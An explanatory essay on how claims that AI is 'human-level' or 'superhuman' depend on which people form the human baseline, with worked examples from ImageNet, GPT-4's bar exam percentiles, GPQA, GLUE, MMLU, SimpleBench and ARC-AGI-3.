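# Which humans should AI be compared with when it is called human-level?

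## What does "human-level" compare a model with?

An AI system is "human-level" at a task when it does the task about as well as people do, and "superhuman" when it does the task better. Researchers usually check such claims on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, by comparing the model's score with that of people who took the same test. The people's score is called the human baseline. The reference group is the people the baseline is supposed to represent, such as adults in general or practising doctors. The people who took the test are often quite different from the reference group, and this can change whether the model counts as human-level or superhuman.

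### The human error rate on ImageNet

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that computer scientists released in 2009. From 2010 its makers ran a yearly contest on part of it. Each program was given a photograph and had five guesses at the right label out of 1,000, which included "hatchet", "geyser" and more than 120 kinds of dog. A program's top-5 error is the share of photographs for which all five guesses are wrong. The 2012 winner, a neural network from the University of Toronto, had a top-5 error of 16.4%. By 2014 Google's GoogLeNet had reached 6.7%, and the organisers wanted to know how people would do.

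To measure how often people mislabel photographs, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, built a web page that showed one photograph beside a list of 1,000 categories, each with 13 example pictures, and let a person choose five. Untrained people found this extremely hard, mostly because they did not know which labels existed, so the team relied on two annotators who had practised. The first practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 test images and got 5.1% wrong. GoogLeNet, the best program of 2014, got 6.8% of the same images wrong. The second annotator practised on only 100 images, then labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong, against 5.8% for GoogLeNet. The choice of annotator therefore determines whether GoogLeNet was slightly worse than a human or made about half as many errors.

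The annotator with the 5.1% error rate was Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford (Karlsson, *No, AI is not Better Than Humans at Image Recognition*). He ran the human experiments for the paper, and says on his Stanford page that people jokingly call him "the reference human for ImageNet".

In 2015, Microsoft's publicity and some press reports presented one annotator's error rate as that of humans in general. That February, a Microsoft Research team that included Kaiming He and Jian Sun reported a top-5 error of 4.94% in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), whose subtitle claimed to surpass human-level performance. The team explained in the paper that the human figure of 5.1% came from a single well-trained annotator on 1,500 images. They also denied that their result made machine vision better than human vision in general, since programs still failed on everyday objects that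 any person would recognise. Microsoft's own announcement, however, said that "humans" "have achieved an estimated 5.1 percent error rate", and VentureBeat's *Microsoft researchers say their newest deep learning system beats humans and Google* gave 5.1% as the error rate "among humans". Later that year Baidu reached 4.58%, and the Guardian told readers that "the typical human gets around 5%" in a story that News Sniffer archived as *Computers now better than humans at recognising and sorting images*.

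No one had measured a typical human. The closest measurement is a small, informal one in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). Five people, members of that research group and a few friends, tried Karpathy's web page without training or a time limit. They got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81%, or a 19% error rate. They weren't a random sample, but if they were close to typical, the program that won in 2012 had already passed the typical person, three years before the headlines appeared.

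They may also have come too early, if the claim was that a machine had beaten Karpathy. The gap between 4.94% and 5.1% is two or three photographs out of 1,500. A score measured on that many images has a sampling error of about one percentage point either way, so the Microsoft result could not show which of the two was better.

Russakovsky and colleagues also calculated another human error rate, which didn't make the headlines. On 204 images that both annotators had labelled, they counted an image as correct if at least one of the two had it right. This "optimistic" human had an error of 2.4%, against 4.9% for GoogLeNet. The comparison favours the humans, because two annotators with five guesses each had up to ten between them, while GoogLeNet had five. But the result suggests that the two annotators made different mistakes, and that a pair working together might beat either of them alone.

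| Who labelled the images | Practice | Images | Human top-5 error | GoogLeNet on the same images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy | 500 images | 1,500 | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Second annotator | 100 images | 258 | 12.0% | 5.8% |
| Either of the two correct | as above | 204 | 2.4% | 4.9% |
| Five untrained people (median) | none | not reported | 19% | not measured |

About 37% of Karpathy's errors came from fine distinctions, such as those between dog breeds, and another 24% from not knowing that the right label was on the list. A dog breeder would have avoided some of the first kind, and more practice would have removed many of the second. Some answers marked wrong may have been correct, because the answer key contained mistakes. Its labels came from crowdworkers, people paid by the task through an online platform. The organisers estimated that 0.3% of the test images they examined had a wrong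 label. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) checked the validation images, on which the annotators had practised, and judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect.

### Five groups that stand in for "humans"

Since then thousands of benchmarks have appeared, and when their makers test people at all, the people usually come from one of five groups.

Most readers probably picture average adults when they see the word "human" on a chart, but few benchmark makers sample them properly. *RAIL* (2026), a hearing and listening test for AI models, used 24 people with normal hearing to represent "a general adult population". Each answered 100 of the 640 questions, so the human score on each question came from fewer than four people on average.

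Crowdworkers on platforms such as Mechanical Turk or Prolific are cheaper and quicker to recruit. Students are even easier to recruit for researchers at a university. *Children's Intelligence Tests Pose Challenges for MLLMs?* (2026), which presents a benchmark modelled on those tests, took its human baseline from students aged 20 to 25, who scored above 90% on every task. Using students does little harm on tasks this easy, because most other adults would probably have scored near the top too, but the choice matters far more when the questions are hard.

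Domain experts are people with credentials or a working record in the field that the test covers, such as chemists for chemistry questions. Top performers are the best people alive at the task, such as champions and leading researchers. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, in 1997, the win was evidence that it could also beat the players Kasparov could beat. Many benchmarks have no equivalent champion. AI Impacts makes this point about ImageNet, where nobody knows how well a gifted person would do after years of training because people do not compete at labeling photographs.

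### What one line on a chart leaves out

Charts of AI progress tend to represent all these people with a single baseline. The *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field, charts the best models on eleven benchmarks, from ImageNet to competition mathematics to operating a computer. It scales every benchmark so that its human baseline equals 100%, and marks that level with a single line labelled "Human baseline". Elsewhere in the chapter, the labels are more specific. The 81.2% baseline for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, is labelled "expert human validators". The 88.6% baseline for MMMU, a test of college-level questions with diagrams and tables, is labelled "human expert (best)".

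In 2024, *Nature* reported on an earlier edition of this survey under the headline "AI now beats humans at basic tasks". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected in *"AI now beats humans at basic tasks": Really?* (2024) that beating people on a benchmark named after an ability, such as reading comprehension, is different from beating them at the ability. Her objection concerns the tasks, but the word "humans" is just as loose. Its meaning depends on which people were tested, which statistic was used and the conditions of the test.

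Benchmark makers often choose their human test-takers by convenience. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) observes that the usual sample is whoever is "easy to get", which in practice means graduate students, collaborators or crowdworkers. Such a convenience sample can give a good measurement of the people in it, but labelling the result "humans" wrongly implies that they represent people in general. One remedy is to test several groups and report their results separately. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of language models' cognitive abilities, gave the same 153 questions to 12 high-school students, 12 doctoral students and 12 IT engineers, and reported a separate mean for each group. The groups are small, but readers can see which of them a model has outscored.

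The same people can yield several human levels, depending on which statistic of their scores is used. The "human experts" in *MMMU* (2023) were 90 college seniors, three in each of 30 subjects, who each answered the 30 questions in their own subject. The paper gives overall scores of 76.2% for the worst students, 82.6% for the medium and 88.6% for the best. No student answered all 900 questions, so each figure has to combine students from different subjects, and "best" means the best out of very few. Stanford HAI set human level at 88.6%, which left the top model in the 2026 *AI Index*, at 88.2%, 0.4 points short. That model was more than five points above the medium students, whose score several earlier models had already passed.

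Other baselines use the mean, which a few careless or unusually good participants can shift, or the median, the score of the person in the middle. Some use a percentile, the share of a group that a score beats, which is meaningless until somebody names the group. Others combine several people's answers into a pooled score, as in ImageNet's 2.4%. A median shows how an ordinary member of the group does and a maximum shows what somebody in it can do, but people who quote "the human score" often have one when they want the other.

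Human scores can depend on the conditions of the test. Practice seems to have mattered a great deal on ImageNet, where the annotator who had trained on 100 images made more than twice the errors of the one who had trained on 500. Two people are too few to separate practice from talent, but nearly half of the less practiced annotator's errors came from overlooking a label that was on the list. Time and tools can matter as much. The students who took the MMMU questions, for example, could consult their textbooks.

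One rule is to test people and models under the same conditions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes giving people the same instructions, answer format and tools as the model. This is sensible, but it can produce odd comparisons. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a model has to build working AI agents for business tasks. Two people also attempted each task, with a soft limit of four hours. To match the model's conditions as closely as was practical, the researchers let them use an AI coding assistant that ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model they were being compared with. The stronger of the two human attempts beat the model on most tasks, but this "human baseline" may show what a person adds to a model more than what a person can do alone.

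*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, recommends that developers who cite a human baseline report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had and how they scored. Developers should also justify summarising the human scores with any statistic other than the mean or the measure used for the model.

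### Why the choice of group needs an argument

Even when people agree on which humans to compare a model with, whether it counts as human-level can depend on its cost and speed as well as its skill. A model can match a person's work at a thousand times the price, or do slightly worse work in a second. AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014) distinguishes AI that is human-level at any cost from AI that is human-level at human cost, and links the second to questions about the labour market.

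Writers rarely agree on the group, though, and some conclude that the phrase "human-level" should be dropped. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human" is an ill-defined class for comparison because people differ in schooling, culture, upbringing and access to tools, and there is no standard way to add up their abilities. On this view, "human-level" expresses a sociological comparison and cannot define anything. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) more pointedly criticizes claims that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of the mental work people do) has already arrived. It argues that when such claims rest on better-than-human performance, they leave "human" unspecified and succeed by "quietly choosing a favorable reference class".

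Romero and colleagues want to keep the comparison but repair it. They propose measuring every ability against the whole world population, on a scale where the share of people who can succeed shrinks by the same factor at each level. If the factor is ten, a question that 1% of humanity can answer sits at level 2, and one that 0.1% can answer sits at level 3. Nobody has tested a sample of all humanity, so they take results from school and reasoning tests such as PISA and ask a language model to estimate how everyone else would have done. Even if these estimates are accurate, which is uncertain, they only show how rare a skill is. A hospital deciding whether a program should read its X-rays needs to know how the program compares with radiologists. Knowing that it beats 99.9% of humanity helps little, because almost nobody has ever read an X-ray.

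The sceptics are right that no group stands for humans in general, but there is clearly a right group and a wrong one for the hospital's comparison. We therefore need to explain what makes a group the right standard for a given claim, whether the claim is about jobs, science or danger.

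## How can the same model be below human level and superhuman?

A program that reads X-rays can beat 99% of adults and still lose to every radiologist. Take the hospital's case with made-up round numbers. Suppose that 1% of adults are radiologists, and that the program reads X-rays better than 75% of them and better than everybody else. To get the share of all adults that it beats, multiply the share it beats in each group by that group's share of the population, and add up:

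99% × 1.00 + 1% × 0.75 = 99.75%

A press release could fairly call this program superhuman, and a quarter of radiologists could fairly reply that it is worse than they are.

A percentile among all adults barely distinguishes one radiologist from another. A program that loses to every radiologist can still beat 99% of adults, and one that beats every radiologist beats 100%, so the whole profession fits within one percentage point. The true share of radiologists is far below 1%, and if it is one adult in 10,000, they all fall between 99.99% and 100%. On the scale that Romero and colleagues propose, with a base of ten, the step from 99% to 99.75% would look larger, going from level 2 to level 2.6.

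A percentile can also change when the mix of people in the group changes, even if nobody's score does. This explains much of an argument about GPT-4 and the bar exam.

### One bar exam score, four percentiles

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the test US law graduates take to become lawyers, with a score "around the top 10% of test takers". GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which is half multiple choice and half essays. The organisation that writes the exam doesn't release percentiles, so any percentile is an estimate. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) found that OpenAI's figure fits a chart from the February 2019 Illinois bar exam, which puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

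Most people who take the exam in February do so because they failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates had taken it before, and repeaters score much lower than first-timers. GPT-4's score falls at about the 68th percentile of July candidates in Illinois. Nearly a quarter of July candidates nationally are repeaters, so Martínez also estimated GPT-4's rank among first-timers alone. He assumed their scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 287.6, worked out its width from New York's pass rate, and got the 62nd percentile.

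Only people who pass become lawyers, and the commonest pass mark is 270. By Martínez's estimate, about 31% of first-timers score below 270 and 62% score below GPT-4. Take away the 31% who fail, and 69% remain, of whom 31 in every 69 score below GPT-4. That is the 45th percentile. (His abstract gives the 48th, which is the figure in his table for a round score of 300.)

| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
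|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | about 95th | about 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The essay percentiles are the least certain. For the bottom row, Martínez excluded everyone with an essay score below 135. He concedes that the assumption behind this cutoff is implausible, since a strong multiple-choice result can make up for weak essays. GPT-4's essay score is also open to doubt. The lawyers who marked its essays had helped to run the original study and reported no training in bar exam marking. They compared its answers with good answers from Maryland and did not report using a formal marking scheme.

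The researchers who first ran the test rejected the lower ranking, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. The 90th percentile is roughly right for February candidates, but few readers would guess that "test takers" meant mostly people who had already failed. For a claim about lawyers, the bottom row is the closest of the four, though people who have just passed an exam are a poor substitute for experienced lawyers at work.

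GPT-4's rank depended on the prompt, even when it was compared with the same group of people. When Martínez gave it each multiple-choice question with only a request to answer, it got 70.9% right. When he added worked examples and more detailed instructions, it got 79.5%. Among people who passed, the first score would rank at the 48th percentile and the second at the 82nd.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) later reported an equally wide spread for a single model, a version of o1 with extra training for programming contests. In simulated contests from Codeforces, a website open to anyone, the model did better than 93% of competitors. At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where countries send their best school-age programmers, it ranked at the 49th percentile. The stronger field probably explains much of the drop, though it can't explain all of it, because the problems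 were also different.

### How filtering pushed the human scores on GPQA apart

The bar exam comparisons used the same questions but different groups of people. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, human scores changed with the choice of questions.

Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote GPQA's 448 four-option questions so that a web search would not give away the answers. Other specialists in the same field then tried each question, as did skilled non-experts who had, or were working towards, doctorates in other fields. The non-experts could use the web and spent more than half an hour on a question on average. On the full set, the experts got 65% right and the non-experts 34%, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). The experts' score rises to 74% without the errors that they recognised themselves, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*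 (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a review of how AI compares with experts.

Most charts use a subset of 198 questions called GPQA Diamond. Its makers kept questions that both experts got right and most non-experts got wrong. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group that collects human baselines, lists scores of 81.2% for the original experts, 21.9% for the original non-experts, and 69.7% for a different sample of experts that OpenAI recruited in 2024.

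The non-experts scored 21.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because the filter removed questions on which they had done well. It would also lower the score of people who knew nothing. Suppose three people guess at every question, and the makers keep only the questions that at most one of them gets right. The chance that all three miss is 27 in 64, and the chance that exactly one is right is also 27 in 64. So nobody is right on half of the remaining questions, and one person in three is right on the other half, which gives an average score of one sixth, or 16.7%. If the three people guessed again on the same questions, their expected score would be 25%.

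The experts' score rose instead. Applied literally, the rule would give the original experts 100%, because it keeps only questions they answered correctly. They scored 81.2%, which suggests that the makers let in some questions that an expert had missed, presumably those where the expert later recognised the mistake. Even so, the questions were chosen partly because these experts had answered them correctly. OpenAI's experts had no such advantage, and they scored 69.7%, much closer to the 65% on the full set. Differences in pay, effort or ability may explain some of the gap between the two samples. But OpenAI's sample is the fairer standard for a model, because the questions were selected without using either those experts' answers or the model's.

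Whether o1 had overtaken the experts depended on which of these baselines was used. It scored 77.3% on Diamond in September 2024, and OpenAI announced that it was the first model to surpass human experts there. But o1 was still below the 81.2% expert baseline that Stanford HAI uses for its charts. The disagreement lasted until that December, when OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7%, above both baselines.

GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored 28% on Diamond, according to figures gathered in *Improvement in reasoning performance of LLMs over time* (2026), a scientist's blog post. This score, too, was above one human result and below another, since non-experts scored 21.9% on the same questions and 34% on the full set. It is also hard to distinguish from guessing.

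Averaging over subjects also hides differences between them. O1 got 92.8% of the physics questions right but only 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. OpenAI did not publish its experts' scores by subject. If the chemists did about as well as the experts overall, o1 was below human experts in chemistry while its combined science score was above theirs.

*Improvement in reasoning performance of LLMs over time* argues that passing 69.7% has nothing to do with being superhuman, since a biologist isn't expected to be good at the physics questions. This would be a serious problem if OpenAI had asked each expert to answer questions in all three sciences. The company did not report how it divided the questions, but the post's own arithmetic suggests that each expert did not answer all three kinds. Experts who got everything right in their own field would still have needed about 55% in the other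 two to average 69.7%, and the original non-experts, who also had doctorates or were working on them, scored far lower. The post's stronger objection is that three specialists working together should get almost every question right, so no score on GPQA could show that a model is better than such a team.

Models are now close to that ceiling. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* listed GPT-6 Astra first in October 2026, with 96.3%. The page shows human scores of 65% and 34% from the full set beside model results from the Diamond subset. This mismatch would have mattered in 2024, but it no longer affects the conclusion because the best models score well above every individual baseline. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls the test "clearly saturated", and Vals AI no longer runs it on new models, according to its *GPQA Diamond* page.

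### Five people can beat a model that beats each of them

Suppose five people answer a set of yes-or-no questions. Each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, meaning that one person's error doesn't make anyone else's more likely. All five are right on 16.8% of questions (0.7⁵), exactly four on 36.0%, and exactly three on 30.9%, so the majority is right on 83.7%. A model that scores 80% would do better than any of these people alone but worse than their majority vote. With 25 such people, the majority would be right about 98% of the time.

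On a four-option test the group does slightly better still, because the right answer can win with two votes if the other three people each choose a different wrong answer. But pooling lowers accuracy when most people are wrong. If five people are each right on 40% of yes-or-no questions, their majority answer is right on only 32%.

Benchmark makers have used both kinds of score as the human baseline. In the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's list, the 95.6% for HellaSwag, a test of common sense, is the accuracy of a majority vote of five crowdworkers, while the 92% for OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, is the accuracy of individuals. If the five workers made mistakes independently, each would need to score only about 82% for their majority vote to score 95.6%. If they tended to make the same mistakes, each would need to score higher. A model that scored 90% on HellaSwag would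 therefore be below the benchmark's "human performance" but might still be above the individual workers who took the test.

How much a group gains depends on how independent its members are. If all five always gave the same answer, their majority would be right 70% of the time, the same as each member. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, gives an extreme example from web design, where companies often show two versions of a page to different visitors and count which one sells more. Dooskin's firm, which sells predictions of these tests, asked 15 experts to pick the winners. They did no better than chance but agreed with each other a good deal, scoring 0.53 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

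A common formula for the number of independent opinions in a group is n / (1 + (n − 1) × r), where n is the number of people and r is the correlation between their answers. For 15 people and a correlation of 0.53, it gives 1.8, the figure that Dooskin reports. Fifteen independent people answering at chance would not have gained from a vote either. But a group this correlated would gain little even if its members were good at the task, because a sixteenth expert would mostly repeat the others' answers. Organisers of forecasting tournaments often combine many people's predictions, and the benefit also depends on how independent those predictions are.

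Developers can pool a model's answers too. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each and 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers. On GPQA Diamond, the same method raised its score only from 77.3% to 78.0%, presumably because o1 kept making the same mistakes. When a comparison pools answers on only one side, whether from 64 attempts by a model or from a committee of people, it favours that side.

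The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to put individuals and committees on a common scale. It used a method that Epoch AI and Google DeepMind had developed for ranking models across different benchmarks, and treated each human group as though it were a model. A single domain expert scored 2.54, level with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a committee of experts scored 2.97. GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, scored 2.81, so whether AI counted as better or worse than experts depended on whether it was compared with one expert or a committee.

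### How long a model stays between groups

Chess programs took about half a century to go from beginner level to surpassing the best human players. Chess players have Elo ratings, which rise and fall with their results. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about three quarters of the points in their games. Beginners have a rating of around 800, average players 1500 and professionals 2200. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the first program at beginner level to 1957 and the first with a higher rating than any human to 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2902, above Garry Kasparov's record of 2851. The 1957 date is uncertain because it comes from a diagram whose source AI Impacts could not find.

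If progress was steady, programs gained about 43 points a year and took some 16 years to get from the level of the average player to that of the professional. Throughout that time, they were better than the average player but worse than the professional. The end date also depends on what counts as passing the best human. Deep Blue beat Kasparov nine years before Rybka's rating, but AI Impacts does not count that win as the crossing, since winning one match does not show that Deep Blue was the stronger player overall. Programs kept improving at about the same pace after they passed the best human. The top program's rating rose by about 47 points a year from 2006, reaching 3558 by 2020.

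AI Impacts (2020) estimates that AI took more than 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman level at Go. In image classification on ImageNet, AI took three years to go from the level of untrained people to that of trained people.

Recent AI systems have moved from below human level to above it more quickly than earlier ones. Margondai and colleagues find that models have repeatedly gone from well below an expert baseline to matching or exceeding it in one to two years, at least on tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems earned 28 of 42 points on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, a silver-medal score, but experts had to translate the problems into formal language and the programs ran for days. A year later the company's Gemini Deep Think earned 35 points, a gold-medal score, working in ordinary language within the contestants'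 time limit. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) reports that GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA in November 2023, below the expert baseline of 70%, and that GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later.

Comparing one or two years on GPQA with 49 in chess exaggerates the change, because the chess figure covers the range from beginners to the best player in history, while the GPQA figure covers only the range from below the typical expert to above. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's estimates are more comparable to the 16 years between average and professional level in chess. The Lab estimates that models passed average people on technical and scientific benchmarks in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and domain experts in 2025, which puts the time from average person to expert at about three years.

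These dates are rough. The levels for most of the human groups are based on only two to four scores each, and the Lab left out 8 of its 38 benchmarks, mainly tests of common sense. When those were included, average people ranked above the experts, because most of the average people's scores came from tests that people find easy but AI systems had done poorly on, while the experts' scores came from difficult science questions. The Lab also projects that models will reach the level of top performers in October 2027. Yet that level is based on two scores, and models had already passed one of them in 2024. A three-time olympiad gold medallist got 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and OpenAI reported 94.8% for o1 that year.

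For some work there may be no single date on which models pass the experts. Margondai and colleagues cite a comparison of AI agents and human experts on AI research tasks, which Stanford HAI reported in 2025. The best agents scored about four times as high as the experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours.

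## Do crowdworkers, volunteers and students stand for the average adult?

Makers of language benchmarks often pay crowdworkers to write the questions or label the answers, so hiring a few more is an easy way to get a human baseline. In SQuAD, a reading test from 2016, the same workers supplied both the reference answers and the human baseline. At least three workers answered each question by reading a Wikipedia paragraph and marking the shortest stretch of text that answered it, at a suggested pace of five questions in two minutes. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) explain in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* that SQuAD's makers treated one worker's answer as the "human" answer and marked it against the others. The human score on SQuAD therefore measures how often hurried crowdworkers agree.

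### Crowdworkers on GLUE and SuperGLUE

GLUE is a set of nine tests on English sentences. When models began to do well on it, Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, hired crowdworkers to measure how much room for improvement was left. They gave each worker 20 practice examples per test, turned away those who got less than 65% right, and took the majority vote of five workers on up to 500 questions. The workers scored 87.1 overall, against 83.9 for the best model.

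Nangia and Bowman called their figure conservative, because people with more training would probably do better. Results from one of the nine tests, which involves judging whether sentences are grammatical, support this. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the crowdworkers scored 66.4, while doctoral students in linguistics had scored 71.3 in an earlier study. The best model scored 65.4, one point below the crowdworkers and about six below the students.

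The models were already well ahead of the workers on another test, which involves judging whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. But the model BERT had trained on 364,000 labelled pairs, while the workers had seen 20. Nangia and Bowman could not write short instructions that matched the official labels, so the workers had little chance of guessing them. When the researchers trained BERT on only 1,000 pairs, it did worse than the workers. Much of its lead seems to have come from training on the habits of this test's labellers.

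*SuperGLUE* (2019) introduced a harder set of tests with a human score of 89.8. By 2023 people ranked eighth on its leaderboard, and Declerck and colleagues examined how the human scores were obtained. Pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour on the tests where they could find it. On most tests, people answered only a small share of the questions given to the models. For BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a short passage, the human score of 89.0% came from 100 of the 3,245 questions. The best model scored 92.4% on the full set. A score near 89% on 100 questions has a sampling error of about six points either way, so this comparison can't show that the model was better.

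Some of the official answers were also wrong or debatable. In one reading question, "Mass of the object" counts as correct and "The object's mass" as incorrect. At a conference in Copenhagen, 25 people judged six pairs of sentences from SuperGLUE's test of word meanings, and for three of the pairs, most of them disagreed with the official answer. A model trained on thousands of such answers can learn their quirks, but a careful reader will lose marks. Declerck and colleagues concluded that there was no good evidence that the language models of 2023 were superhuman, or that people were still better.

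For most of its tests, SuperGLUE used only crowdworkers who had scored at or above the median in training, so they were not a cross-section of crowdworkers, let alone of adults.

### Three human scores on MMLU

MMLU has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) reported that Mechanical Turk workers got 34.5% right, when guessing would get about 25%. They estimated that experts would get 89.8%.

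The expert figure for MMLU is an estimate, and nobody took the test to produce it. Many of the questions come from practice papers for real exams, so the researchers used the 95th-percentile score on those exams, which is about 87% for the US medical licensing exams. Where no such figure existed, they made "an educated guess". The result describes an imaginary person who would be near the top in all 57 subjects. GPT-3, the strongest general-purpose model of the day, got 43.9%, nine points above the crowdworkers and 46 below the imaginary expert.

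Two years later, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) reported a much higher score for people without special expertise. The researchers believed they were the first to test people on MMLU, which suggests that few readers had noticed the 34.5%. They hired five people through a data-labelling company, at $20 an hour or more, and had each answer 100 questions without looking anything up. Four averaged 57.2%. The researchers excluded the fifth, who scored 84%, because their experiment was about people supervising a model that knows more than they do.

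That decision was reasonable for the experiment, but it makes 57.2% a poor estimate of what such people can do. With the fifth person included, the average is 62.6%. The model in the study also got 57.2% when it simply answered the questions, which ties with the average of the four. With the best method the researchers tried, it got 65.6%, which is above the average of all five but just below the four people's pooled score of 66.0%.

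These differences don't matter for today's models on MMLU. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) reports that these models score above 90%, higher than even the imaginary expert's score.

### Crowdworkers and students on the same task

English speakers use "they" for several people, for an unspecified person ("every student should bring their book") and, increasingly, for one specific person. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) tested how well 73 people and more than 40 model-prompt combinations could tell these uses apart in Reddit comments. The models labelled 174 comments and each person labelled 48.

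Most of the people were crowdworkers from Prolific. Those who had listed "English language" among their areas of expertise did only as well as those who had not. Hartmann suspects that many workers did not take the label to mean linguistics. Seven local students, whom he had picked for their good results in linguistics classes, scored about 12 points higher, although English was their second language.

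| Who labelled the comments | People | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers who claimed expertise in English | 41 | 68.5% |
| Other crowdworkers | 25 | 69.0% |
| Local students | 7 | 80.8% |
| Majority vote of the students and the self-described experts | 48 | 86.2% |
| Kimi K3, the best model | – | 94.5% |
| The best student | 1 | 95.7% |

The gap between the students and the crowdworkers may be partly due to chance, because there were only seven students. If the two groups were equally good, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in ten.

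Kimi K3 beats every group average here, so the claim that a model beats people at this task is well supported. The size of its lead varies, from 26 points over the self-described experts to 14 over the students and 8 over the majority vote. A weaker model that scored 75% would do better than the typical crowdworker but worse than the typical student.

The best student did slightly better than Kimi K3. On the comments that this student labelled, no model got more than 89.9%, about three comments fewer than the student. But the best of 73 people is likely to be lucky as well as good, so this is weak evidence that any person can reliably beat the models.

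Low attention probably explains some of the crowdworkers' errors. Hartmann also calculated an average after removing people who did worse than chance on a few check questions and keeping the better half of the rest. This group, almost all crowdworkers, averaged 78.5%, close to the students' average without this selection.

All 73 people were women aged 20 to 27, so none of the averages is a score for adults in general. Hartmann wanted the people most likely to do well, and young women tend to lead changes in language.

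### Nine people on SimpleBench

SimpleBench tests everyday reasoning with questions about space, time and social situations, many of them trick questions. Its makers wanted questions that people would find easy and models would find hard. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page, the human baseline of 83.7% comes from nine people who answered some of the 213 questions.

In November 2025 SimpleBench's website still had the heading "Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models", and Google's Gemini 3 Pro led its leaderboard with 76.4%. A year later the website had a line through "Still Surpasses" and through a sentence saying that people outperformed every model, including Claude Fable at 81.9%. The AI vendor Tabbit reports that a later version, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 86.6%.

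It is hard to tell when a model passed the average person on SimpleBench. People's scores on such tests vary, and if the standard deviation was ten points, the average of the nine people tested could be off by seven points in either direction. Claude Fable may have been ahead of the average person at 81.9%, or its successor may still be behind at 86.6%. This uncertainty didn't matter when the website first reported that people were ahead, because o1-preview, the best-known model on it, had scored 41.7%.

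The makers call the nine people "non-specialized", which rules out experts but does not make them typical.

### Broader samples of the public

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) tested 486 members of the public on puzzle games that come without instructions. Participants came to a testing centre in San Francisco for 90 minutes and received between $115 and $140, plus $5 for each game they finished. About ten people tried each game. The benchmark includes only games that at least two people finished, and the paper describes it as 100% solvable by humans.

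This doesn't mean that the average person can finish the games. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 games that anyone can play online. Added together, they show that people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. In 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half of the players finished. (The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* makes a similar complaint about the previous version, where it argues that the listed human score of 100% should be about 53%.)

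The baseline for scoring models leaves these failures out. For each level of a game, it is the median number of actions among the people who completed that level. A model that matches the median gets full credit for the level, and one that needs twice as many actions gets a quarter, because the formula squares the ratio of the median to the model's count. A score of 100% therefore matches a typical *successful* player, and an average member of the public would score well below it.

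In March 2026 the best model scored 0.5%. Later that year, *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) added software that let Claude Opus 5.0 look back at earlier screens and keep notes. With this help, the model finished all 25 public games in 57.4% fewer actions than the human baseline. The public games are easier than the private ones used for official scores, but on them the model is clearly better than the typical successful player. With the official set-up and no extra software, the same model scored 40.7%. That score could be above or below the average for everyone who sat down to play, including those who gave up, even though it looks far below human level.

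ARC-AGI-3's sample is broader than most, but it isn't representative of adults. It consists of people in or near San Francisco who could spare 90 minutes on a Monday, Wednesday or Friday. The ARC Prize Foundation calls the panel for each game "small" and "uncontrolled".

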